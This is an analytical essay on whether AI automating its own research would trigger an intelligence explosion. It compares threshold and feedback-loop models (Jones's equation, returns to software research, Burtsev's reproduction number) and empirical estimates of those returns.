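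The 2025 takeoff forecast first estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. A step requiring ten years of human research takes one year if research runs ten times as fast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicted that a superhuman coder alone would speed up AI progress substantially. The December model assumes smaller speed-ups before full automation than *AI 2027* did. It also makes the benefit of automated coding depend on how long experiments wait for computing power.

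In the December model, the skill that matters most after coding is research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI goes from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher faster if it already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly. Once AI does all the research, the simulations diverge widely. Superintelligence follows within months in some, while in others progress slows to a halt until the project gets more computing power.

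With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its milestone dates. Many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, so these probabilities are best treated as informed opinions.

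### Several thresholds or only a slope

The milestones in the AI Futures model can be seen as points on a gradual slope, because the model uses the same formulas throughout. But they are also thresholds in a modest sense, because passing one changes what a developer needs in order to speed up progress, even if the speed itself does not jump. After AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, and research taste matters more. After AI has automated research, the number of human researchers no longer matters. These changes make the milestones less arbitrary than Davidson's 20%.

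Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* says that some analysts treat full automation of AI research as a single critical threshold that would set off runaway progress. In the AI Futures model, full automation corresponds to the superhuman AI researcher milestone, the second of five. Progress can still peter out after that milestone, so reaching it does not guarantee an explosion in this model.

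On a pure slope, by contrast, no event marks the start of an explosion. Suppose AI software initially takes a year to double in efficiency, and each doubling makes research 7% faster, after allowing for the growing difficulty of the work. The first ten doublings take about seven and a half years, the next ten just under four, and the ten after that just under two. By then, one doubling takes less than two months instead of a year, even though no doubling was more than 7% faster than the one before it.

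A forecaster who accepts several thresholds has to predict several dates, and evidence about one may be of little help in predicting the next. AI could master coding within a year and then take ten years to acquire good research taste. A forecaster who accepts a gradual slope has to estimate how fast progress will be at each point, and can name a date only after deciding what speed counts as an explosion. In the example, feedback was strong enough to sustain acceleration from the first year, so a threshold defined by feedback strength would have been crossed more than a decade before anything that looked like an explosion.

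### Abrupt results from gradual inputs

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have weaker predecessors, but denied that their effects would rise in proportion to their abilities. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane. He also said that no one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions.

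He applied this to Christiano's claim about mediocre self-improvement. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI within about 10,000 years, a very short time compared with the evolution of the brain. By analogy, he suggested, AI might be mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it became excellent. He accused Christiano of assuming, without saying so, that "before" meant five years rather than five days.

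Yudkowsky also returned to the "very huge gap" in behaviour between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. How much the gap matters depends on how long a generation takes. At 1.001, doubling takes about 693 generations, which is a short time for neutrons but would be about 173 years for AI if each generation took three months to train. For the crossing to be abrupt, the factor would have to rise well above 1, or each round of improvement would have to become far shorter. Yudkowsky thought both were possible, because developers could give a working system a hundred times as many chips and some of its thinking could run 10,000 times as fast as a person's. But those are further assumptions about AI that the behaviour of uranium does not support.

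Research could also speed up abruptly without hundreds of generations. While people must do a tenth of the research, AI cannot make the whole more than ten times as fast, however good it is at the rest. When AI takes over that tenth, the limit disappears. Smoothly rising abilities could therefore produce a sudden increase in speed at the last step, unless something else, such as computing power, immediately imposes a new limit. This is a better argument for a single threshold than the pile, because it is clear what would change. The threshold would be at the last task that AI cannot do, which need not be the task that requires the most intelligence.

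### Observations that would separate the views

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed measuring how well AI could make further AI progress without human input. He expected performance to improve continuously, and predicted that when AI took over from people, its improvements would at first come at about the same pace as theirs had. Yudkowsky held that progress would take off at some sufficiently high level, as it did when humans evolved from earlier hominids. It would support Yudkowsky's view if the score stayed near zero through several generations of AI and then rose steeply, or if the time between improvements fell from years to weeks when AI took over. A steadily rising score and little change in pace at the handover would support Christiano's.

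AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in May 2026, and no intelligence explosion had followed by early October. If that counts as mediocre self-improvement, the interval between mediocre and excellent has lasted longer than Yudkowsky's month. This favours Christiano's account of the approach to full automation, but it doesn't show what happens when people are no longer involved.

The gap between competitors would help show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right. If AI research speeds up and rivals keep matching the leader's results within months, small innovations are probably spreading as Hanson expected. A lead that grew with every round would suggest that the leader's improvements come mainly from its own earlier ones. Secrecy could also widen the lead, so an observer would need to know whether the leader had stopped publishing its methods or releasing its models.

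A smooth record of test scores is much less informative, because the single-threshold view allows abilities to rise smoothly up to the threshold. Ordinary economic growth is also weak evidence, since Yudkowsky expected it to continue until shortly before the end. The effect of stronger feedback on progress would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that feedback is still below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If it passed that level and progress sped up only slightly, a feedback threshold would exist but crossing it would be a minor event. If progress instead sped up sharply soon afterwards, with no sudden increase in computing power or staff to explain it, that would be strong evidence for a decisive threshold.

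## The case that the threshold lies in the feedback loop

A third view is that an explosion has a threshold, but that an AI system could not reach it just by becoming clever enough. It is a feedback threshold, crossed when gains in AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes that self-amplifying improvement begins when AI and the research around it cross a stability boundary, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence".

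Supporters of this view have made it precise by adapting an equation that economists already used for ordinary technological progress.

### Jones's equation for the growth of ideas

The economist Charles I. Jones introduced the equation in 1995. In Ord's notation it is:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
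- λ (lambda) is the returns-to-effort exponent, which is at most 1. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 52% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, which is above 0. If it is 0.5, each doubling of A takes the same researchers about 41% longer than the one before, because ideas get harder to find.

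With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. Keeping that rate steady requires ever more researchers. Jones suggested that technology itself had increased their number by allowing the population to grow exponentially.

### AI researchers in place of people

If AI does the research, better technology directly increases the number of researchers. Ord follows recent economic work in letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software. He writes AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

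rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates without any more chips or people. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential. Progress therefore accelerates when the exponent on A in the original equation, 1 + λ − β, exceeds 1.

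This condition does not depend on A. If the exponents are constant, it holds at every level of efficiency or at none, so AI software could become a million times more efficient without crossing the threshold. Research could cross the threshold if one of the exponents changed, or when AI replaced human researchers, since L = C × A is true only if AI does all the work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson derived the same condition in a different way in their 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation. They imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing, because the work triples each time while the workforce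 only doubles.

If each doubling requires only 50% more papers than the last, going from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. The tipping point between the two cases is where each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson express this balance as r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They also count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling efficiency would. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

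Jones's equation shows why this condition is the same as Ord's. For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Technology therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so r = λ/β. Since β is positive, λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β, exceeds 1. Ord also calls this exponent r, so values of "r" from the two papers are not comparable, although the critical value of both is 1.

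### A crossing that does not look explosive

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Then Ord's exponent is 1.1 and Eth and Davidson's ratio is 1.2, so the loop is above the threshold. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table shows how much more efficient the software becomes in each case if the first doubling takes six months.

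| Time since start | Below threshold (λ = 0.5, β = 0.6) | At threshold (λ = β) | Above threshold (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 times | 4 times | 4.2 times |
| 3 years | 36 times | 64 times | 170 times |
| 5 years | 220 times | 1,000 times | 65,000 times |

The three cases are almost the same after a year, and would be hard to tell apart by measuring real software, but after five years they are very different. Above the threshold, the doubling times add up to about 7.5 years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. That would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but for the first few years it would look like ordinary rapid progress.

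The ratio λ/β determines which side of the threshold the loop is on, but not how fast progress accelerates. If λ were 0.12 and β were 0.1, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 1.4% less time than the last, and the doubling times would add up to about 36 years. When Forethought calculates speed, it adds up research effort with no loss for duplication, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With the same ratio, each doubling would then take 11% less time than the last, and the total would be about 4.6 years. Measuring the ratio accurately would not be enough to date an explosion.

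The starting speed matters too. Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when AI takes over all AI research. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They estimate, very roughly, that this is comparable to how fast the best AI systems were already improving through better software and more hardware combined. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, until r falls, perhaps because software is approaching physical limits.

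### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation with AI labour has only one route from better AI to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that works for several routes and does not require constant exponents. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. For each route by which better algorithms affect the rate of algorithmic improvement, they multiply the elasticities of its steps, then add the products for all the routes. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

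Their baseline model has two routes. Existing algorithms directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. The condition is therefore:

direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on research) > 1

In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the direct effect is 1 − β, or 0.5. When AI does all the research, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 1% to AI labour, which speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is 0.5 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.1, the same as Ord's exponent. If people still do much of the work, and the same improvement speeds up research by only 0.3%, the total drops to 0.8. The loop is then below the threshold, even though ideas are no harder to find.

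If each part of research effort depends on past discoveries in the same way, Cunningham and colleagues can rearrange the condition as a product:

return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities > 1

In Jones's equation the return to research is λ/β, which is Eth and Davidson's r. Their condition, r > 1, is the special case in which the other two terms multiply to 1, as they do when AI supplies all the labour and a one per cent gain in efficiency adds one per cent to it. Before then, an r above 1 is not enough. In the example with people still doing much of the work, r is 1.2, but the other two terms multiply to only 0.5, so the product is 0.6. (Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration uses this form of the condition.)

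The same method can include money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable still. One such loop needs no algorithmic progress, because a company can spend its revenue on larger training runs with its existing algorithms. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration might therefore sustain it together. When several stocks grow at once, the test is no longer a simple sum over routes, but the critical value is still 1.

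### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev defines an equivalent for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share that survives the pipeline ÷ rate at which research hardens

Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity without any losses. Some of that gain is lost when the AI's work fails evaluation, waits for human review or never makes it into the next model. Burtsev calls the share that survives operational closure. It measures how well the whole process works, not how independent the AI is, so people can take part in every step without lowering it much if they check and use the AI's work efficiently. The hardening rate is how quickly further progress gets harder.

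The effect of a small improvement grows with each trip round the loop if the reproduction number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Suppose two laboratories have the same AI, with a recursive gain of 3 and a hardening rate of 2, but half the potential gain survives in the first laboratory and 80% in the second. Their reproduction numbers are 0.75 and 1.2, so they are on opposite sides of the threshold even though they have the same AI.

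Burtsev measures ability by the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, recursive gain corresponds to λ in Jones's equation and the hardening rate to β, so the reproduction number is again λ/β. His model adds such losses to the simple equation, along with a delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research.

Because of the delay, research could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1, an improvement takes half a year to return as faster research, and the pace and difficulty of research have the starting values in Burtsev's reference scenarios. By his formula, the effect of a small extra improvement would take about 87 years to double, or about 12 years if research ran ten times as fast. However fast research ran, doubling would take at least about 3.6 years, because each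 half-year trip round the loop multiplies the effect by at most 1.1. Only a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number could reduce that minimum.

Rapid progress is also possible below the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because it accelerates the useful feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. How steeply test scores rise is therefore not evidence of whether AI has crossed the threshold.

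He illustrates this with simulations on a scale where present ability is 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 0.5, superintelligence is 0.8 and the limit of the current approach to AI is 1. He sets the pace so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, roughly in line with recent surveys of experts. The surviving share of the gain starts at half and rises with ability. In the table, the highest reproduction numbers are calculated from his formula, and the times come from his simulations.

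| Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the loop never comes near the threshold, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, the loop rises slightly above the threshold and falls below it again well before AGI. An observer who treated human-level AI as the signal would miss the whole period of amplification, even though it leaves a permanent lead. Only the highest gain produces something resembling the explosion Good described, with less than half a year between AGI and superintelligence. Burtsev chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct measurements of them exist,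 so these results are not forecasts.

In all these simulations the amplification ends, because research gets harder without limit as ability approaches the ceiling of the current approach. A new approach could raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification. The feedback might then cross the threshold several times in each direction, and a single date for the threshold would mean little.

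Burtsev's last result is that laboratories can cross the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose an improvement worth one unit in either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units in the other. Each laboratory alone would produce less than one unit from each unit of improvement, but together they produce 1.2. In his simulation of an open research community, three developers who are each below the threshold share their improvements freely. They get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive laboratories in another simulation, despite putting in 20% less research effort.

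This complicates the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected leaks of information to prevent any one project from getting far ahead, and Burtsev's result is compatible with that. But leaks could also take the whole field over the threshold. In that case, regulators who examined each company separately would find every one of them below it.

### Generation time and vertical asymptotes

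In Jones's equation with AI labour, growth is either at most exponential or reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord objects that the form of the equation rules out anything in between. If the rate of change of A were A × log(A), A would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number, perhaps by learning from the others. Ord acknowledges that this intermediate range is narrow in a continuous model, and that duplicated work or the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas could easily push growth out of it.

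It becomes much wider when he accounts for AI improving in steps. Jones's equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but in practice it cannot do so until one generation time has passed. If generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite.

In the worked example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the continuous equation gives infinite efficiency after about 7.5 years. If the same growth takes place in three-month steps, and each step uses only the AI that existed when it began, software after 7.5 years is about two million times as efficient as at the start. Growth is still faster than exponential, and efficiency is by then more than doubling every three months, but the curve has no vertical asymptote, meaning there is no date at which it reaches infinity.

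Ord proves that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. AI's ability would then become infinite even if each generation improved it by the same fixed amount. Generation times of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also approach zero, but their total is infinite, so there is no asymptote however large the improvements are.

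The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Ord points out that real chips could not keep improving on this schedule, because factories need time to make each new generation and physics limits how fast chips can run.

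He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops are short, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon run out of improvements. Retraining a model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines can take decades. If every useful loop has a minimum length and each pass through it improves AI by about the same percentage, he expects growth to speed up while generation times are falling, settle at a fast exponential rate, and eventually level off.

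This result applies only to the strict definition of an intelligence explosion, since an explosion in the loose sense needs no asymptote and could happen with a fixed generation time. Ord also warns against inferring an asymptote from rising growth rates. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. He suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

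### Whether the loop can replace ability

These models are highly simplified, and their results depend on their form as well as their inputs. Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of cumulative effort produces a fixed number of software doublings. They cite similar patterns in other technologies, such as the steady fall in the cost of solar panels each time total production doubles. But much of that evidence concerns production rather than research, and they say that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis.

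It is also unclear what the equations measure. Ord notes that when A stands for efficiency, the result is strictly an explosion of cheap AI labour, not of intelligence. He sees this as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at work that is harder to judge. The feedback loop could then be well above the threshold without leading to superintelligence.

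Whether progress is accelerating at all can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players' strength. Since that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Measured progress in AI could likewise speed up on one reasonable scale and not on another, so anyone who claims that research has passed the threshold must specify the scale. Ord found that the condition for a vertical asymptote is less sensitive to this choice.

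The strength of feedback can also change. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI research makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result of such one-sided improvement a "growth spurt". Feedback might be strong enough to sustain acceleration for a while, then weaken as the unimproved process comes to make up most of the cost. Because feedback can weaken in this way, and because Ord's condition depends on the whole course of future growth, a measurement taken this year could not confirm that an explosion was under way. Ord would treat a total elasticity above 1 as limited evidence of an explosion.

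Ability affects the feedback loop by changing these quantities. An AI that cannot do research has no recursive gain, just as Yudkowsky's mice would be no help in redesigning mice. In Burtsev's simulations, the surviving share of the gain rises with ability. When recursive gain is 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75 and passes 1 when ability is about 0.11, roughly a fifth of the way from the present to AGI. That value is an ability threshold for this particular simulated research system. With a recursive gain of 6, the system starts above the feedback threshold, and with a gain of 0.5, no level of ability is enough to reach it.

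So Burtsev is right that the crossing does not occur at a particular level of intelligence, if this means that no single level applies to every research system. But ability still matters, because for a given laboratory, with a given way of using AI and a given supply of undiscovered ideas, there may well be a level of AI ability at which feedback becomes strong enough for an intelligence explosion.

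The automation threshold similarly depends on the feedback loop. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rearranged condition, if the return to research is 3, acceleration begins once a one per cent improvement in algorithms raises effective research effort by a third of a per cent, which could happen while people still do much of the work. If the return is 1.2, the same improvement has to raise effort by about 0.83 per cent, which probably requires AI to do most of the work. If the return is below 1, even complete automation is not enough unless the same improvement raises effort by more than one per cent.

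## The case that reaching a threshold would not cause an explosion

Sceptics can accept that AI will match or outdo the best human researchers and still expect no explosion. In terms of the feedback models, they think the returns to software research are below 1, or will fall below 1 soon after AI takes over the work. The older arguments for this view are based on the nature of intelligence and the history of science. More recently, researchers have tried to measure the returns directly.

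### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave the best-known version of the older case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is not a property of the brain alone. In his view, a mind is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Most of what a modern person can do depends on language, books, tools and other people. Chollet argued that a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them, and noted that people with exceptional IQ scores seldom make exceptional contributions to science. He concluded that civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual mind, designs new forms of intelligence over generations.

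Chollet's argument is a strong objection to Good's picture of a single machine that designs its successor unaided. It is weaker against an AI company, where the systems would have the company's code, computers and records of past experiments, and millions of copies of themselves to work with. Much of the environment that matters for AI research is digital. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, whereas in biology they might have to wait for slow and costly experiments. But the same paper reports that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Chollet's argument is therefore a more plausible case for expecting AI to improve fastest where it can check its own work than for expecting no acceleration at all.

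His second argument was that science is already a self-improving system. It produces computers, instruments and statistical methods that make later research easier, and the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years. But he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years. Exponentially growing effort had brought only linear progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He expected AI research done by AI to meet similar obstacles.

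This argument depends on the choice of scale, because progress can look linear on one scale and not on another, as with chess ratings. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that it may be unclear whether a model of research should use a measure, its logarithm or its exponential. Nobody knows which of these a judgement about the importance of discoveries in physics resembles. Chollet's observation is good evidence that research gets harder, but it can't show whether the returns are above or below 1.

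In *State of play of AI progress*, an essay published by Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is similarly sceptical about current systems. He expects AI to become far better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, but he thinks software development will face much the same constraints as before.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examined the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad argued that this is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters should provide correspondingly strong evidence.

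He also gave reasons to expect that growth would not be sustained: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can delay a whole process, and computing is subject to physical limits. Even exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. He found nothing in Chalmers's or Bostrom's arguments that justified expecting sustained growth. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that returns do not diminish from one generation to the next, which is the point in dispute, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance apply to only part of the path to superintelligence.

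Thorstad's demand is reasonable, and the philosophical arguments do not meet it. However, he disputes a stronger claim than an intelligence explosion in the loose sense, in which a few years of progress are compressed into a few months. That would require growth to last through perhaps ten or twenty doublings, after which it could stop. His reasons for doubt suggest that growth must end eventually, but they give little indication of when.

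Some limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Other limits may be further off. Eth and Davidson, in their paper for Forethought, compare AI training with human learning. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so thirty years of growing up and education take about 10²⁴ operations. By early 2025 the largest AI training runs used nearly 10²⁶. If the estimate for the brain is about right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings, and training could improve further because human learning is unlikely to be the most efficient possible.

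### Ideas getting harder to find

The main evidence for diminishing returns comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared the growth rate of a technology with the amount of research behind it. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found a similar pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole, which had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

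These figures show that progress would keep slowing for a constant number of human researchers, but not that it would slow for AI researchers, whose number rises with the quality of the software. For AI researchers, the outcome depends on how much research effort each doubling of the technology requires, and semiconductors look much less discouraging on this measure. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, so the technology doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Returns of about 5 are far above the critical value of 1. They did not lead to an explosion in chip progress because people did the research, and research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire and pay them.

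Other fields give very different results. For the whole US economy, the data collected by Bloom and his colleagues imply returns of only about a third. The figure for chips may also be too high. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. But they warn that the calculation wrongly credits research with improvements that factories made through practice and larger-scale production.

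AI software could resemble either case, so we cannot settle the question with data from other industries. The sample is also selective. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not decide how to count the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. They also measured research by spending, which, as Chan and colleagues note, covers equipment as well as people. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay roughly constant while AI labour grew, so the returns to labour alone would be lower than the returns to spending.

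### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues tried to measure the returns in software directly. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works only when both grow steadily, but real progress is uneven. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, jumped in efficiency in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random variation to Jones's equation and used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions to give a range of plausible values.

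The central estimate was 1.4 for computer vision, where research effort was measured by the number of authors publishing in the field. For other kinds of software, it was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

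*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning and, for the first time, language models. Its central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table gives each paper's ranges, which have an estimated 90% chance of containing the true value. The chances are rough calculations from those ranges, assuming that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

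| Field | 2024 range | Chance that returns exceed 1 | 2025 range | Chance that returns exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 | About 85% | 0.7 to 2.1 | About 75% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 | About 70% | 0.4 to 2.7 | Just over half |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 | About 40% | Not estimated | – |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1.3 to 6.9 | Over 95% | Not estimated | – |
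| Language models | Not estimated | – | 1.1 to 3.2 | Over 95% |

Taken at face value, the table favours an explosion, especially since language models are the most relevant case, but the ranges cover only the uncertainty within the model, and the choice of data may matter more. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming effort had no effect, so in those cases the model is a poor basis for estimating the returns to research.

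It is also unclear whose research to count. Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the work. Ho and Whitfill got a different result when they measured research by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing instead of by papers. In their figures for 2022 to 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. With their weight of two thirds on computing, these rates imply returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold. They suspect this estimate is too low because it leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly.

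The most recent estimate, from September 2026, is almost the same. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the computing power used for experiments each triple every year, which gives returns of 1. They list several competing estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the answer changes a great deal with the choice:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns if research effort triples yearly |
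|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training of language models | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than this now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, current returns are lower than the table suggests.

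Eth and Davidson used judgement to combine several kinds of evidence. Besides the estimates from 2024, they looked at algorithms across computer science, where efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4, though they advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". They then adjusted upwards, by up to a factor of two each time, for improvements made after initial training and for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for returns was 1 to 4.

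Computing power was growing rapidly during all this progress, but it would stay fixed in a software explosion. To allow for this, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range whose midpoint in ratio terms is 1. They put the chance of a software explosion after full automation at 30% to 60%, if hardware stayed constant and society did not intervene. As an example of a harsher correction for fixed computing power, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which leaves every central value below 1.

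The evidence therefore does not establish that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, or that diminishing returns would prevent one. The sceptics' position would be stronger if measured returns were consistently well below 1, as they are for the whole economy.

### Human data and AI researchers

All the historical estimates come from research directed by people, and two of Chollet's reasons for diminishing returns apply specifically to people. A new researcher needs decades of education, and large groups of people struggle to share what they know. A developer can train an AI once and copy it, and the copies could share a record of every experiment. Eth and Davidson therefore expect AI researchers to lose less through duplicated effort than people do. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it at the relevant scale, and identical copies might have the same ideas more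 often than different people would.

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on the roughly 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on jobs lasting up to eight hours, about one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or from 2 million to 200 million if a day's work could take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many.

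They estimate that even at the current pace of software improvement, such a workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. Chollet's second argument therefore partly supports the opposite conclusion. If exponentially growing effort produces linear progress, then compressing seventy years of growth in effort into two or three years should compress the progress as well, unless something other than effort determines the pace.

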